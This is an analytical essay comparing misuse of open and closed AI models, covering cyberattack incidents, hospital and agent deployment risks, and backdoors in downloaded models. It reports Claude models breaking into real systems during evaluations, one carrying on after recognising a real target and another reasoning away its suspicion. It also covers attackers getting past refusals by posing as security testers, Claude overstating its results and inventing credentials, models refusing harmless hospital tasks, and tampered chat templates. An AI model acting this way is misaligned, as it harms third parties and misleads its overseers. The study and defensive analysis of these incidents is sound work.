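In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, who it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a framework in which Claude split a large attack into small technical tasks and gave them to sub-agents. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, found and tested flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people approving the main steps.

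The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude overstated its results and sometimes invented login details, so the hackers had to check its work.

The campaign shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail against a determined group. It also shows that a closed developer can respond to such a failure, since Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. But closing an account doesn't stop its owner from moving to another model, and Anthropic's report can't show what the group did next.

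### Accidents in Anthropic's own tests

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Each model was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open by mistake.

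| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, took login details and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used login details stolen from a security company | Suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it |
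| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 needed an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, to publish its package. The account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

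The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, and says these would have blocked the attacks. It sees the incidents mainly as failures of the test setup. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, likewise blames faulty test environments, which long-established security standards could have prevented. Those faults explain how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company's system. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also mentions a separate incident that the UK's AISI reported from its tests of Mythos 5.

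Like the Hugging Face breach, these accidents show that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't make it safe for its developer to run. An open model with similar abilities could have done the same in the same faulty environment, so the accidents aren't evidence that closed models are more accident-prone.

These break-ins are also unusual because the number of test runs behind them is known. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. No comparable review exists for open models, which thousands of people test on their own machines. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion, so these attacks might never have become public if Anthropic hadn't checked its records.

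### The attack on Taiwan's government

The most prominent attack attributed to open source AI took place in Taiwan from 1 to 4 July 2026. The Israeli security firm Dream found an archive of the attackers' files and published its analysis on 12 August. The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas attackers had used AI agents against government agencies, but said the agencies had "handled" the incident, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

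Up to eight agents worked in parallel over 12 waves of attacks. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) says the agents mapped 21 connected systems and broke into 85 employees' accounts by trying passwords based on staff ID numbers. With 84 of those accounts, they could enter other internal systems without logging in again. They took more than 2,500 personnel records, then scanned a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies for similar weaknesses.

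CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the hackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models", but the only open source products it names are Hermes and OpenClaw. Both are agent frameworks, programs that give a model tools and instructions, and they can work with open or closed models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes eight open source models, apparently confusing models with agents. It also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who points out that Dream's report "does not identify the model".

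The models at first refused some of the work, and the attackers got past these refusals by calling it an authorised security test. They wouldn't have needed to do this with a copy retrained not to refuse, so they probably used at least one model with its refusal training intact. That could have been a closed model, an open one on a company's servers or an unaltered download.

So this attack can't yet count as evidence for or against open weights. It does show that freely available frameworks can make an attack faster. Like open weights, those frameworks can't be recalled, even if every capable model is closed.

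### A hacker who used an open model as a service

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a lone Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent ran on Hermes with a DeepSeek model. When told to start a file server, the agent accidentally put the hacker's whole working folder online, including passwords, target lists and records of its own attacks.

In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent worked without further instructions. It found 84 installations of a program with a known flaw, decided they weren't worth pursuing and searched for a more promising flaw. It chose one in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and found three vulnerable installations, but their settings prevented the attack. All the confirmed damage, including the theft of data from three organisations, came from attacks that the hacker carried out by hand.

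This hacker used DeepSeek's own paid service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account. The hacker also tried Western models through a proxy that made the requests harder to trace. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that it had refused requests and disabled an account it linked to the hacker.

This is some evidence that a closed model's safeguards can push an attacker towards a more permissive provider. It is weak evidence about the effect of publishing the weights, since the hacker could have done the same with a closed DeepSeek model that was equally permissive.

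Some attackers use open and closed models together. Cyber Security News (2026) describes a June operation against Taiwan that used Claude Code to run commands and DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan attacks and write scripts. A tally of incidents could count it under open models, closed models or both. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, says DeepSeek more than doubled Chinese hackers' attacks, but it also lists Claude Code and ChatGPT among their tools.

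### Sexual abuse imagery

The evidence against open models such as Stable Diffusion is strongest for sexual images of children and of adults who didn't consent. Since Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 survey, the problem has spread to video. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The figures don't show how many came from open models.

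One of the largest known cases of misuse came from a closed service, xAI's chatbot Grok. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

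The two totals are not comparable. The charity counted videos its analysts confirmed as criminal, while the campaign group used a sample to estimate the number of images in a much broader category. Grok's output was also unusually easy to count because so much of it was public. People who make such images with an open model at home may share them only in private groups, or not at all.

Keeping Grok's weights secret protected nobody while xAI allowed the requests. A closed model in a popular app can do more harm than an open one that takes some skill to install. But the company running a closed model can restrict it later, whereas nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already have. In January X restricted the feature and said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way, although Reuters reporters still obtained some sexualised images later.

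### The software flaws of October 2026

Several serious software flaws in October 2026 seemed to test the warnings about AI hacking. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Both companies have published some open models, but their most capable ones are closed.

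Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers did exploit the flaws, but on a small scale at first. By 26 October they had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of widespread attacks.

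PHP2Shell was part of a much larger increase in recorded software flaws. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, and that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. Even at a steady percentage, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles.

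None of this shows how much open models contributed. Defenders found and reported the PHP flaws, which is what supporters of AI-assisted security hope for. The attacks on the decoy servers might have involved an open model, a closed one or no AI, since defenders can rarely tell from an attack what wrote it.

### Lambert's second thoughts

In late September, Fasano and colleagues warned that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals. Nathan Lambert replied in an essay on 6 October, shortly before the October flaws became news, that the model had been public for over a month with little sign of serious attacks. Lambert added that if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden transformation. The predictions of disaster seemed to be wrong so far.

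The test period was short, since GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only 39 days when the essay appeared. Dream's findings on the attack on Taiwan also became public 39 days after the attack ended, so a similar attack with GLM-5.3 might not have come to light by then. Anthropic disclosed its earliest test accident about three months after it happened. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*, notes that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model, and that Lambert admitted having much to learn about computer security.

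By 25 October, Lambert and a co-host, Florian Brand, were asking on the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether they had been wrong. Lambert answered five days later in an essay, where he first checks whether anyone had predicted a catastrophe. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert thinks the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came closer with a warning of "chaos", though so far the chaos has mostly affected companies that run large digital services.

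Lambert concludes that the earlier argument was largely right, but is "nervous" about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and gives more credit to the safety researchers who predicted a period of instability. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers it weak evidence because criminals were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help them.

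This is a reasonable position, though October's events didn't test it well. Neither the rise in discovered flaws nor the lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 shows whether criminals are using it. The prediction of disaster is also harder to disprove than Lambert suggested, because a serious attack with an open model might look like any other.

### Why misuse of open models is harder to see

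According to Blanco, Lambert observed in the 6 October essay that public information links most known AI attacks to closed models. But Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block attackers who use them. Both could be right, since Lambert was describing documented attacks and Saxe was predicting what attackers would do. However, the 2025 espionage campaign shows that Saxe's prediction does not always hold.

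The developer of a closed model can search its records, link misuse to an account and publish what it finds. When someone runs an open model privately, the only record is on that person's machines, and the victim of an attack usually can't tell which model was behind it. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the July breach, Fortune reported, and OpenAI identified it from its own records. If a criminal had run the same agents on a private server, the model might still be unknown.

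Outsiders often learn which tools attackers used only because the attackers were careless. Dream found the archive from Taiwan, and Unit 42 found an exposed folder. Trend Micro's details of an AI-assisted campaign against six Mexican government bodies came from leaked conversations. Careful attackers are missing from this evidence, and they may be the most likely to run a model privately.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Developers of closed models don't notice all misuse of them, and they decide what to publish about it. Reporters may call an attack "open source" because it used an open source framework, as in the Taiwan case. Companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to publicise the dangers of open ones.

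A count of recorded attacks could mislead readers about which kind of model criminals use more. Suppose that in one year criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 300 with open models on their own machines. If investigators identify the model in 60% of the closed cases and 5% of the open ones, the public record contains 60 closed cases and 15 open ones. The record would then include four times as many attacks with closed models, even though criminals carried out three times as many with open models.

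Correcting the error requires knowing how often investigators identify each kind of model, which the public record doesn't show. If they identify the model in between 2% and 50% of the attacks that use open models, the 15 known attacks could represent a total of anywhere from 30 to 750.

Even a complete count wouldn't settle whether open or closed models are riskier. Attacks vary in severity, from exposing a single password to shutting down a hospital. Use also varies, and Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of it. If open and closed models had each been involved in the same number of equally serious attacks, the rate per unit of use would be twice as high for open models. The count would also leave out what the attackers would have done without the model, which marginal risk depends on.

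### What better data would look like

Incident reports could at least record which model the attackers used, whether they had altered it, whether they ran it themselves or used it through a company, and how investigators know this. Public databases often lack this information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646*, which covers the Taiwan attack, names the makers of the two agent frameworks but lists the model makers only as "large language model developers". Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups that attack with six other incidents, including the lone hacker's campaign and an AI agent's escape from a test. This grouping is useful for defenders, who have to stop all of them, but not for comparing open and closed models.

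A random sample would be more informative than a collection of cases that happened to become public. Security firms could choose past break-ins at random, look for evidence of which model was used, and publish how often they found none. Police could look for similar evidence on the computers they seize. This would work especially well for abuse imagery, because someone who makes images at home may still have the model's files on the computer. Arrests don't produce a random sample of offenders, but they would provide evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's monitoring.

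Researchers could also compare attacks before and after a major release. If the kinds of attack GLM-5.3 is good at had risen sharply after 28 August while other attacks stayed level, that would be evidence of added harm, even if nobody could identify the model used in any one case. This comparison is difficult because closed models improve at the same time, and attackers get new ideas from published patches whatever model they use.

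It would also help to know what happens to people whom closed developers turn away. OpenAI knew that it had disabled the hacker's account, and Unit 42 had files showing that the hacker relied on DeepSeek. It took both firms' information to show that the hacker had been turned away from one model and had used another. If developers and security firms regularly matched such records, they could estimate how many attackers give up after a refusal and how many switch models.

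Thallam suggests that the US Congress could require companies to report incidents. The record of laboratory accidents would then depend less on voluntary disclosures like Anthropic's. The rule could also cover companies that host open models, but it wouldn't cover criminals who run models privately, so investigators would still need evidence from victims' systems and seized machines.

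## How the place of use changes which system is riskier

The record of misuse can't show whether open or closed models do more harm overall. But a hospital or company choosing a model only needs to know which risks rise and which fall in its own setting. Those risks vary between settings and depend on how well the organisation looks after the system.

### What "context" consists of

When people say that an AI system's risk depends on context, they may mean any of these things:

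- who uses the model, which could be a trained nurse, a careless employee or a criminal;
- the task, since a mistake in a prescription does more damage than one in a newsletter;
- the data and tools the model can reach, such as patient records, email or a program that deletes files;
- who hosts and maintains the model, and so decides who can log in and how soon to install corrections;
- what stands between the model's output and the world, such as a filter, a doctor who checks each answer or a limit on what a robot can pick up.

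Publishing a model's weights changes who can host it, and therefore who can filter its answers or cut off a user. An organisation can often set the other safeguards itself, whichever model it chooses. For example, a hospital can let a model read records but not alter them, or have a pharmacist approve every prescription it drafts.

There are three common ways to get a model's help:

| | Closed service | Open model on a host's servers | Self-hosted open model |
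|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | The developer | The host | Only the user, if the server is secure |
| Who can end access | The developer, or a government that orders it to | The host, though the user can move to another | Nobody can delete the user's copy remotely |
| Who repairs the system | The developer | The host | The user |
| Who can filter the output | The developer and the user | The host and the user | The user |

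Two organisations can therefore face different risks from the same open model. The consultancy IntuitionLabs argues in *Can Life Sciences Companies Use Chinese AI Models Safely?* (2026) that whether drug companies can use Chinese models safely and legally depends almost entirely on how they deploy them, not on the models' country of origin alone. A company that types trial data into a chatbot hosted in China sends the data there, but it can avoid this by running the same weights on its own servers.

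### A hospital with patient records

Privacy is the main reason for a hospital to run its own model. An American hospital may send patient data to a closed service if the supplier signs an agreement to protect it under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But Nahm, Yin and colleagues point out in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* that the hospital then depends on the supplier's policies and prices. Dermatologists have particular reason to worry about privacy, because their records include photographs of identifiable patients with stigmatised conditions. In 2021 a British online dermatology service disclosed patients' photographs without proper authorisation.

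Measures that protect the public can increase this exposure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so it can investigate jailbreaks. This helps Anthropic catch criminals, but a hospital's data would stay longer on someone else's computers.

Self-hosting no longer needs expensive equipment. Nahm and colleagues estimate that a workstation costing about $3,500 can run a model with 14 to 33 billion parameters. They put cloud subscriptions suitable for clinical use at $30 to $60 per person per month, or $2,880 to $5,760 for four doctors over two years. The workstation's price doesn't include the time spent maintaining it.

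A model usually has to be compressed to fit on such a machine, for instance by storing its weights as less precise numbers. This can shrink a 140-gigabyte model to about 35 gigabytes, but it can also weaken the model's reasoning and make biased or harmful answers more common. A hospital therefore can't rely on safety tests of the full model. Nahm and colleagues advise testing the exact version doctors will use, and retesting after any change in compression or hardware.

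A hospital that has a model's weights can also test the model on its own patients and retrain it. This could help people with dark skin, for whom dermatology AI has tended to be less accurate. However, a model's accuracy can decline as a hospital's patients or record-keeping change, and a hospital working alone may take longer to notice. Nahm and colleagues think a closed service may be better for the hardest diagnostic questions, sudden surges in demand and clinics without technical staff. A clinic could combine the two by using a local model for routine notes and, with the patient's consent, sending difficult cases to a closed model.

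Chinese hospitals adopted self-hosted models quickly. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025) examines public statements by China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and finds 58 uses of DeepSeek at 48 of the hospitals by June 2025. At least 37 of the 58 ran on private systems, and the hospitals did not say how they ran the others. The model helped with diagnosis in 35 of the 58.

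Only 21 of the 58 disclosures mentioned an assessment before use, 13 gave results, and 5 named both risks and countermeasures. None explained how the hospital had tested the model. Hospitals may have done more testing than they announced, so these figures are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor testing. But Shen reports in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* that a team of medical researchers in China warned of risks to safety and privacy, and that at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek by early March 2025.

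### Harmful orders to a robotic attendant

The models that are best for privacy may be worse at refusing harmful orders. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a robot that helps in a patient's room. They simulated the room and the robot, so the test measured each model's decisions, not how well a machine carried them out.

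The researchers used AI to write 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. Examples include ignoring an emergency alarm, giving one patient another's medicine and showing a patient's records on the television. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to write the instructions for three categories, so the researchers had the smaller GPT-4.1 mini write them.

Each model received a list of 11 things the robot could do and a description of the room, which held three patients, a nurse and a visitor. It then got one instruction, which it could refuse or turn into commands for the robot. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the percentage of responses that broke at least one principle.

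The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%, about as bad as the worst open-weight models, so a proprietary model isn't necessarily safe in this setting.

Newer models had lower violation rates in both groups, though closed models tended to have lower rates than open-weight models released at the same time. Among open-weight models, larger ones also had lower rates. Nakao and Takemoto estimated the effects of size and release date together, using standard deviations, which measure how widely the models varied. A model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) had a violation rate about 10.5 percentage points lower, and one released a standard deviation later had a rate about 13 points lower. Size and release date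 accounted for nearly all the differences between families of open models, but the calculation covered only four families.

Size may also explain part of the gap between open and closed models. The open models ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, but closed developers don't publish their models' sizes, so the researchers couldn't compare models of equal size. Google's closed Gemini models averaged 28.0% and its open-weight Gemma models 64.4%, so the gap can be large even within one company, but Gemma models are small enough to run on modest hardware. The study is therefore weak evidence that openness itself makes a model less safe. It is more useful to a hospital choosing between a small model on its own computer and a large closed one, because those options also differ in size.

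The rates, including the 73% for open models, apply only when someone gives a harmful order, which should be rare on a well-run ward. If someone gave ten such orders in a year, a closed model with the median rate would break the ethical principles about twice, and an open one about seven times. A nurse who had to approve the robot's actions might prevent some of that harm.

Models were more likely to obey harmful orders that sounded routine, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine, than orders to steal or smash things. A model often can't tell whether a doctor has authorised such a change. A system that checks who gave the order and what that person is allowed to do would help with both open source and proprietary models.

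Refusing too much is also dangerous in a hospital, because a robot that won't fetch equipment in an emergency can hurt a patient. When the researchers rewrote the 270 instructions to make them harmless, the models still refused 11.9% on average. Claude models had the lowest violation rates, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

The simplest remedies did little to reduce violations. Of 14 models with extra medical training, only 7 had lower violation rates than the general models they came from. Reminders to act responsibly cut the average rate of the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminders also made one of these models, a small medical version of Gemma, refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions.

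GPT models wrote most of the test and judged the answers, so shared biases may have affected the results. The test also used direct orders without jailbreaks and included no model released after April 2026. Nakao and Takemoto say that even the best models they tested shouldn't control a robot near patients without supervision.

### When a supplier has to switch a model off

A hospital that uses a closed service can lose it without warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department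 had sent the order.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

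The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, though customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers the week before, at the government's request.

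The interruption probably did little damage to hospitals. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too briefly for many to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Losing a model that a hospital had tested and used for a year would be much worse. Hospitals can also lose a model without a government order, because developers routinely retire old versions. Nahm and colleagues note that hospitals then have to retest the tools they built on the old version.

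Many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies handle about 88% of large American businesses' use of AI models through APIs. One outage, price rise or government order could therefore affect many businesses at once. The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but the concern is reasonable.

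A self-hosted model would have kept running through such an order, though it could still fail if the hospital's hardware broke down. A government could also ban businesses from using a particular open model, as US officials reportedly considered doing with Chinese ones. A law-abiding hospital would then have to stop using its copy, although a criminal could carry on. A company that hosts an open model for others can lose its service too, but its customers may find another company offering the same model. A hospital that prefers a closed model can reduce the risk by keeping an open one ready as a backup.

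### Hidden flaws in downloaded models

Anyone can alter an open model and share the result, so a hospital might download a tampered one. The tampering could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose, such as a particular phrase in a request. Ordinary tests may miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

Checking the model's files doesn't solve this problem. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a safer file format can stop harmful code from running when someone opens a model, but the model can still behave harmfully. The survey adds that few people use the digital signatures and automatic scans Hugging Face offers, and that hosting sites have no shared standard check for tampering. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that scanners examine what a file does when it loads, but a backdoor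 takes effect later, when the model is answering requests.

Files that come with the weights can be dangerous too. One is the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a tampered template can make a model give subtly wrong answers or misdirect an AI agent, even if the weights are unchanged. Established software projects often keep records that trace a program from source code to finished product, but open models have no equivalent for templates.

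These papers show that such attacks work, but not how often hospitals download a tampered model. Tanveer (2026) warns in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that an organisation may deploy a downloaded model without anyone checking its behaviour. A hospital takes a bigger risk if it downloads a medical version by an unknown author than if it downloads the original from the developer.

An organization that runs an open model on its own computers can compare the model files' digital fingerprints with those the developer published, which would reveal any later change. It can also block the model's internet access, so that a hidden instruction to send records elsewhere would fail. A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the developer's own version was clean. A closed model could have the same problem, and its customers have no weights to examine, but its developer can replace the faulty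 model for everyone.

### Poor upkeep

A self-hosted model keeps records private only if the hospital protects the server. Many people run open models with a free program called Ollama. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day internet scan in which two security companies found 175,108 Ollama servers that strangers could reach, in 130 countries. Many were online only briefly, and 13% of them accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

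In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a serious flaw in Ollama. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) says the flaw could let a stranger without a password read parts of a server's memory, including users' conversations and the keys to other systems. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed and named health care among the sectors most at risk.

*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama's developers released a fix on 25 February, ten weeks before Cyera's announcement. A hospital that installed updates promptly was therefore safe from the flaw before it became widely known, while a server without the update stayed vulnerable.

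SentinelLABS says that Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, unless the owner changes a setting to open it to the internet, but Cyera says it accepts outside connections from the start. Either way, a hospital should check the setting itself.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a later and much lower count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI systems, only 2% of which required a login through the web. The counts use different methods, so they can't show whether the problem is shrinking. They also come from companies that sell security products, and they don't show how many of the servers belonged to hospitals. But they leave little doubt that many people who run their own models fail to protect them. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says that many organisations adopt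 open models for privacy and control without dealing with the risks.

### Adding up a hospital's losses

The table uses invented figures to show how these risks might combine for a hospital. It lists expected losses per year in thousands of euros. An expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost, so a figure of 50 for data exposure could mean a 1% yearly chance of a breach costing €5 million.

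| | Closed service | Self-hosted model | Self-hosted, poor upkeep | Self-hosted, good output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 50 | 25 | 150 | 25 |
| Lost access | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful output | 20 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 115 | 240 | 75 |

The self-hosted model starts out slightly ahead because its better privacy and more dependable access outweigh its more harmful output. The difference is too small to settle the choice, since the closed service would come out ahead if the penalty for harmful output were 77 instead of 70.

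The self-hosted model costs twice as much as the closed service when it is poorly maintained, but clearly less than the closed service when it has a good filter. The hospital uses the same weights in all three self-hosted columns, so the differences among them come entirely from how it runs the model.

A hospital may not know in advance how well it will maintain the server. If the chance of poor upkeep is *p*, the expected loss without the filter is 115 + 125*p*, which exceeds the closed service's 120 once *p* is above 4%. With the filter it is 75 + 125*p*, which exceeds 120 once *p* is above 36%. The hospital can therefore accept a higher chance of poor upkeep with the filter, assuming the filter still works on a badly maintained server. A clinic with no technical staff might reasonably put its chance of poor upkeep above 36% and choose the closed service.

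The totals leave out the cost of running each system. With a good filter, self-hosting saves €45,000 a year in expected losses, but that saving disappears if staff, hardware and the filter together cost the hospital over €45,000 a year more than a subscription would. A small clinic might also choose a system with a higher expected loss, if that loss is made up of many small ones, because the clinic may be unable to accept a 1% chance of losing €5 million.

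The figures would differ for an open model run on a hosting company's servers. The host would handle repairs, and the hospital could change hosts if it lost access, but patient data would still leave the hospital. Harmful output would cost about as much as with the self-hosted model unless the host or the hospital added a filter.

### A company agent that can change files

An agent that can edit or delete files may do damage before anyone reads its output. Attackers may also try to hijack it, and closed American models resisted hijacking for longer than GLM-5.2 did in the US government's tests. That favours a closed service for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

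Closed models are still dangerous as agents if nobody limits what they can do. Liu and colleagues tested open and proprietary models as agents that save memories and build their own tools. The agents sometimes learned bad shortcuts or reused unsafe tools, and written reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

Suppose a company's AI agent carries out 20,000 tasks a year, and it mistakenly deletes something important in 1 of every 10,000 tasks with a closed model and 3 of every 10,000 with an open one. The company can then expect two serious deletions a year with the closed model and six with the open one. If an employee has to approve every deletion and catches 90% of the mistakes, the open model's total falls to 0.6, well below the two expected from the closed model without approval. Approval would also cut the closed model's total to 0.2, so the choice of model would still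 matter, but the difference would be 0.4 deletions a year instead of four.

A closed service can also interrupt an agent's work. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's new filter flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. The older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers them, so part of an agent's overnight work may come from a model the company hasn't tested for that job.

A company that hosts its own model controls when the model changes and keeps its code on its own machines. However, an exposed server is much more dangerous if the model can use tools. More than 48% of the servers that SentinelLABS found reported this ability. A stranger might be able to ask the model to list the passwords in the company's files, without having to break in. If the company uses a host's server instead, the host handles basic security, but the company still has to decide which files the agent can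 access.

### A security team

A team that defends computer systems wants the most capable model it can get, which is usually a closed one. It also needs a model that will handle real attack code, and closed models' refusals hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July. A defender can ask a closed developer for special access, but can lose that too. Only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, for defensive work. The June order cut them off along with everyone else, and international partners had to wait longer than American ones to regain access.

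With a self-hosted model, investigators can keep stolen passwords and attack logs on their own machines and train the model not to refuse. In an emergency, they can run it on a network with no internet connection, which limits what a backdoor could send out. But the model may be less capable than the best closed one, and the team has to set it up before an attack. The logs may also contain text the attacker wrote, so the team has to guard against it hijacking the model. Still, security professionals are better placed than a small clinic to keep the server safe.

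An open model on a hosting company's servers is quicker to set up than a self-hosted one, but the team has to trust the host with its data, and the host's filters may block the same requests as a closed model's. A team could use a closed model for planned work, such as searching its own software for flaws, and keep a self-hosted open model for emergencies.

### An anonymous attacker

The privacy and control that make self-hosting attractive to a hospital also help a criminal, who can avoid a closed service's filters, monitoring and account bans. A company that hosts open models may have similar safeguards, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

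Governments also have less power over published models. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could not have removed copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

An attacker may not need a computer powerful enough to run the model. Strangers can send requests to many of the exposed servers that SentinelLABS found, while the owners pay for the electricity and nobody monitors the use. At least 201 of the servers ran with instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. Many were on home internet connections, so an attacker could make malicious traffic appear to come from an ordinary household.

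### Why the hospital's total leaves out strangers

The hospital's figures measure only deployer's risk. They leave out the harm a ransomware gang might do with the same open model, which the gang can download no matter which system the hospital chooses.

If third parties cause *X* thousand euros of harm a year with a model that is already public, this harm belongs in both columns. The totals become 120 + *X* for the closed service and 75 + *X* for the self-hosted model with a good filter, so the difference is still 45, however large *X* is. This holds even if the hospital is one of the gang's victims, because it would face that danger with either system.

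One user can affect *X* slightly. A hospital that leaves its server exposed lets strangers use its model for free, and one that publishes its own retrained version may give them new abilities. Many customers choosing open models may encourage developers to publish more of them, but a single hospital's choice makes almost no difference.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model can't leave out *X* in the same way, because its decision determines how much of that harm becomes possible.
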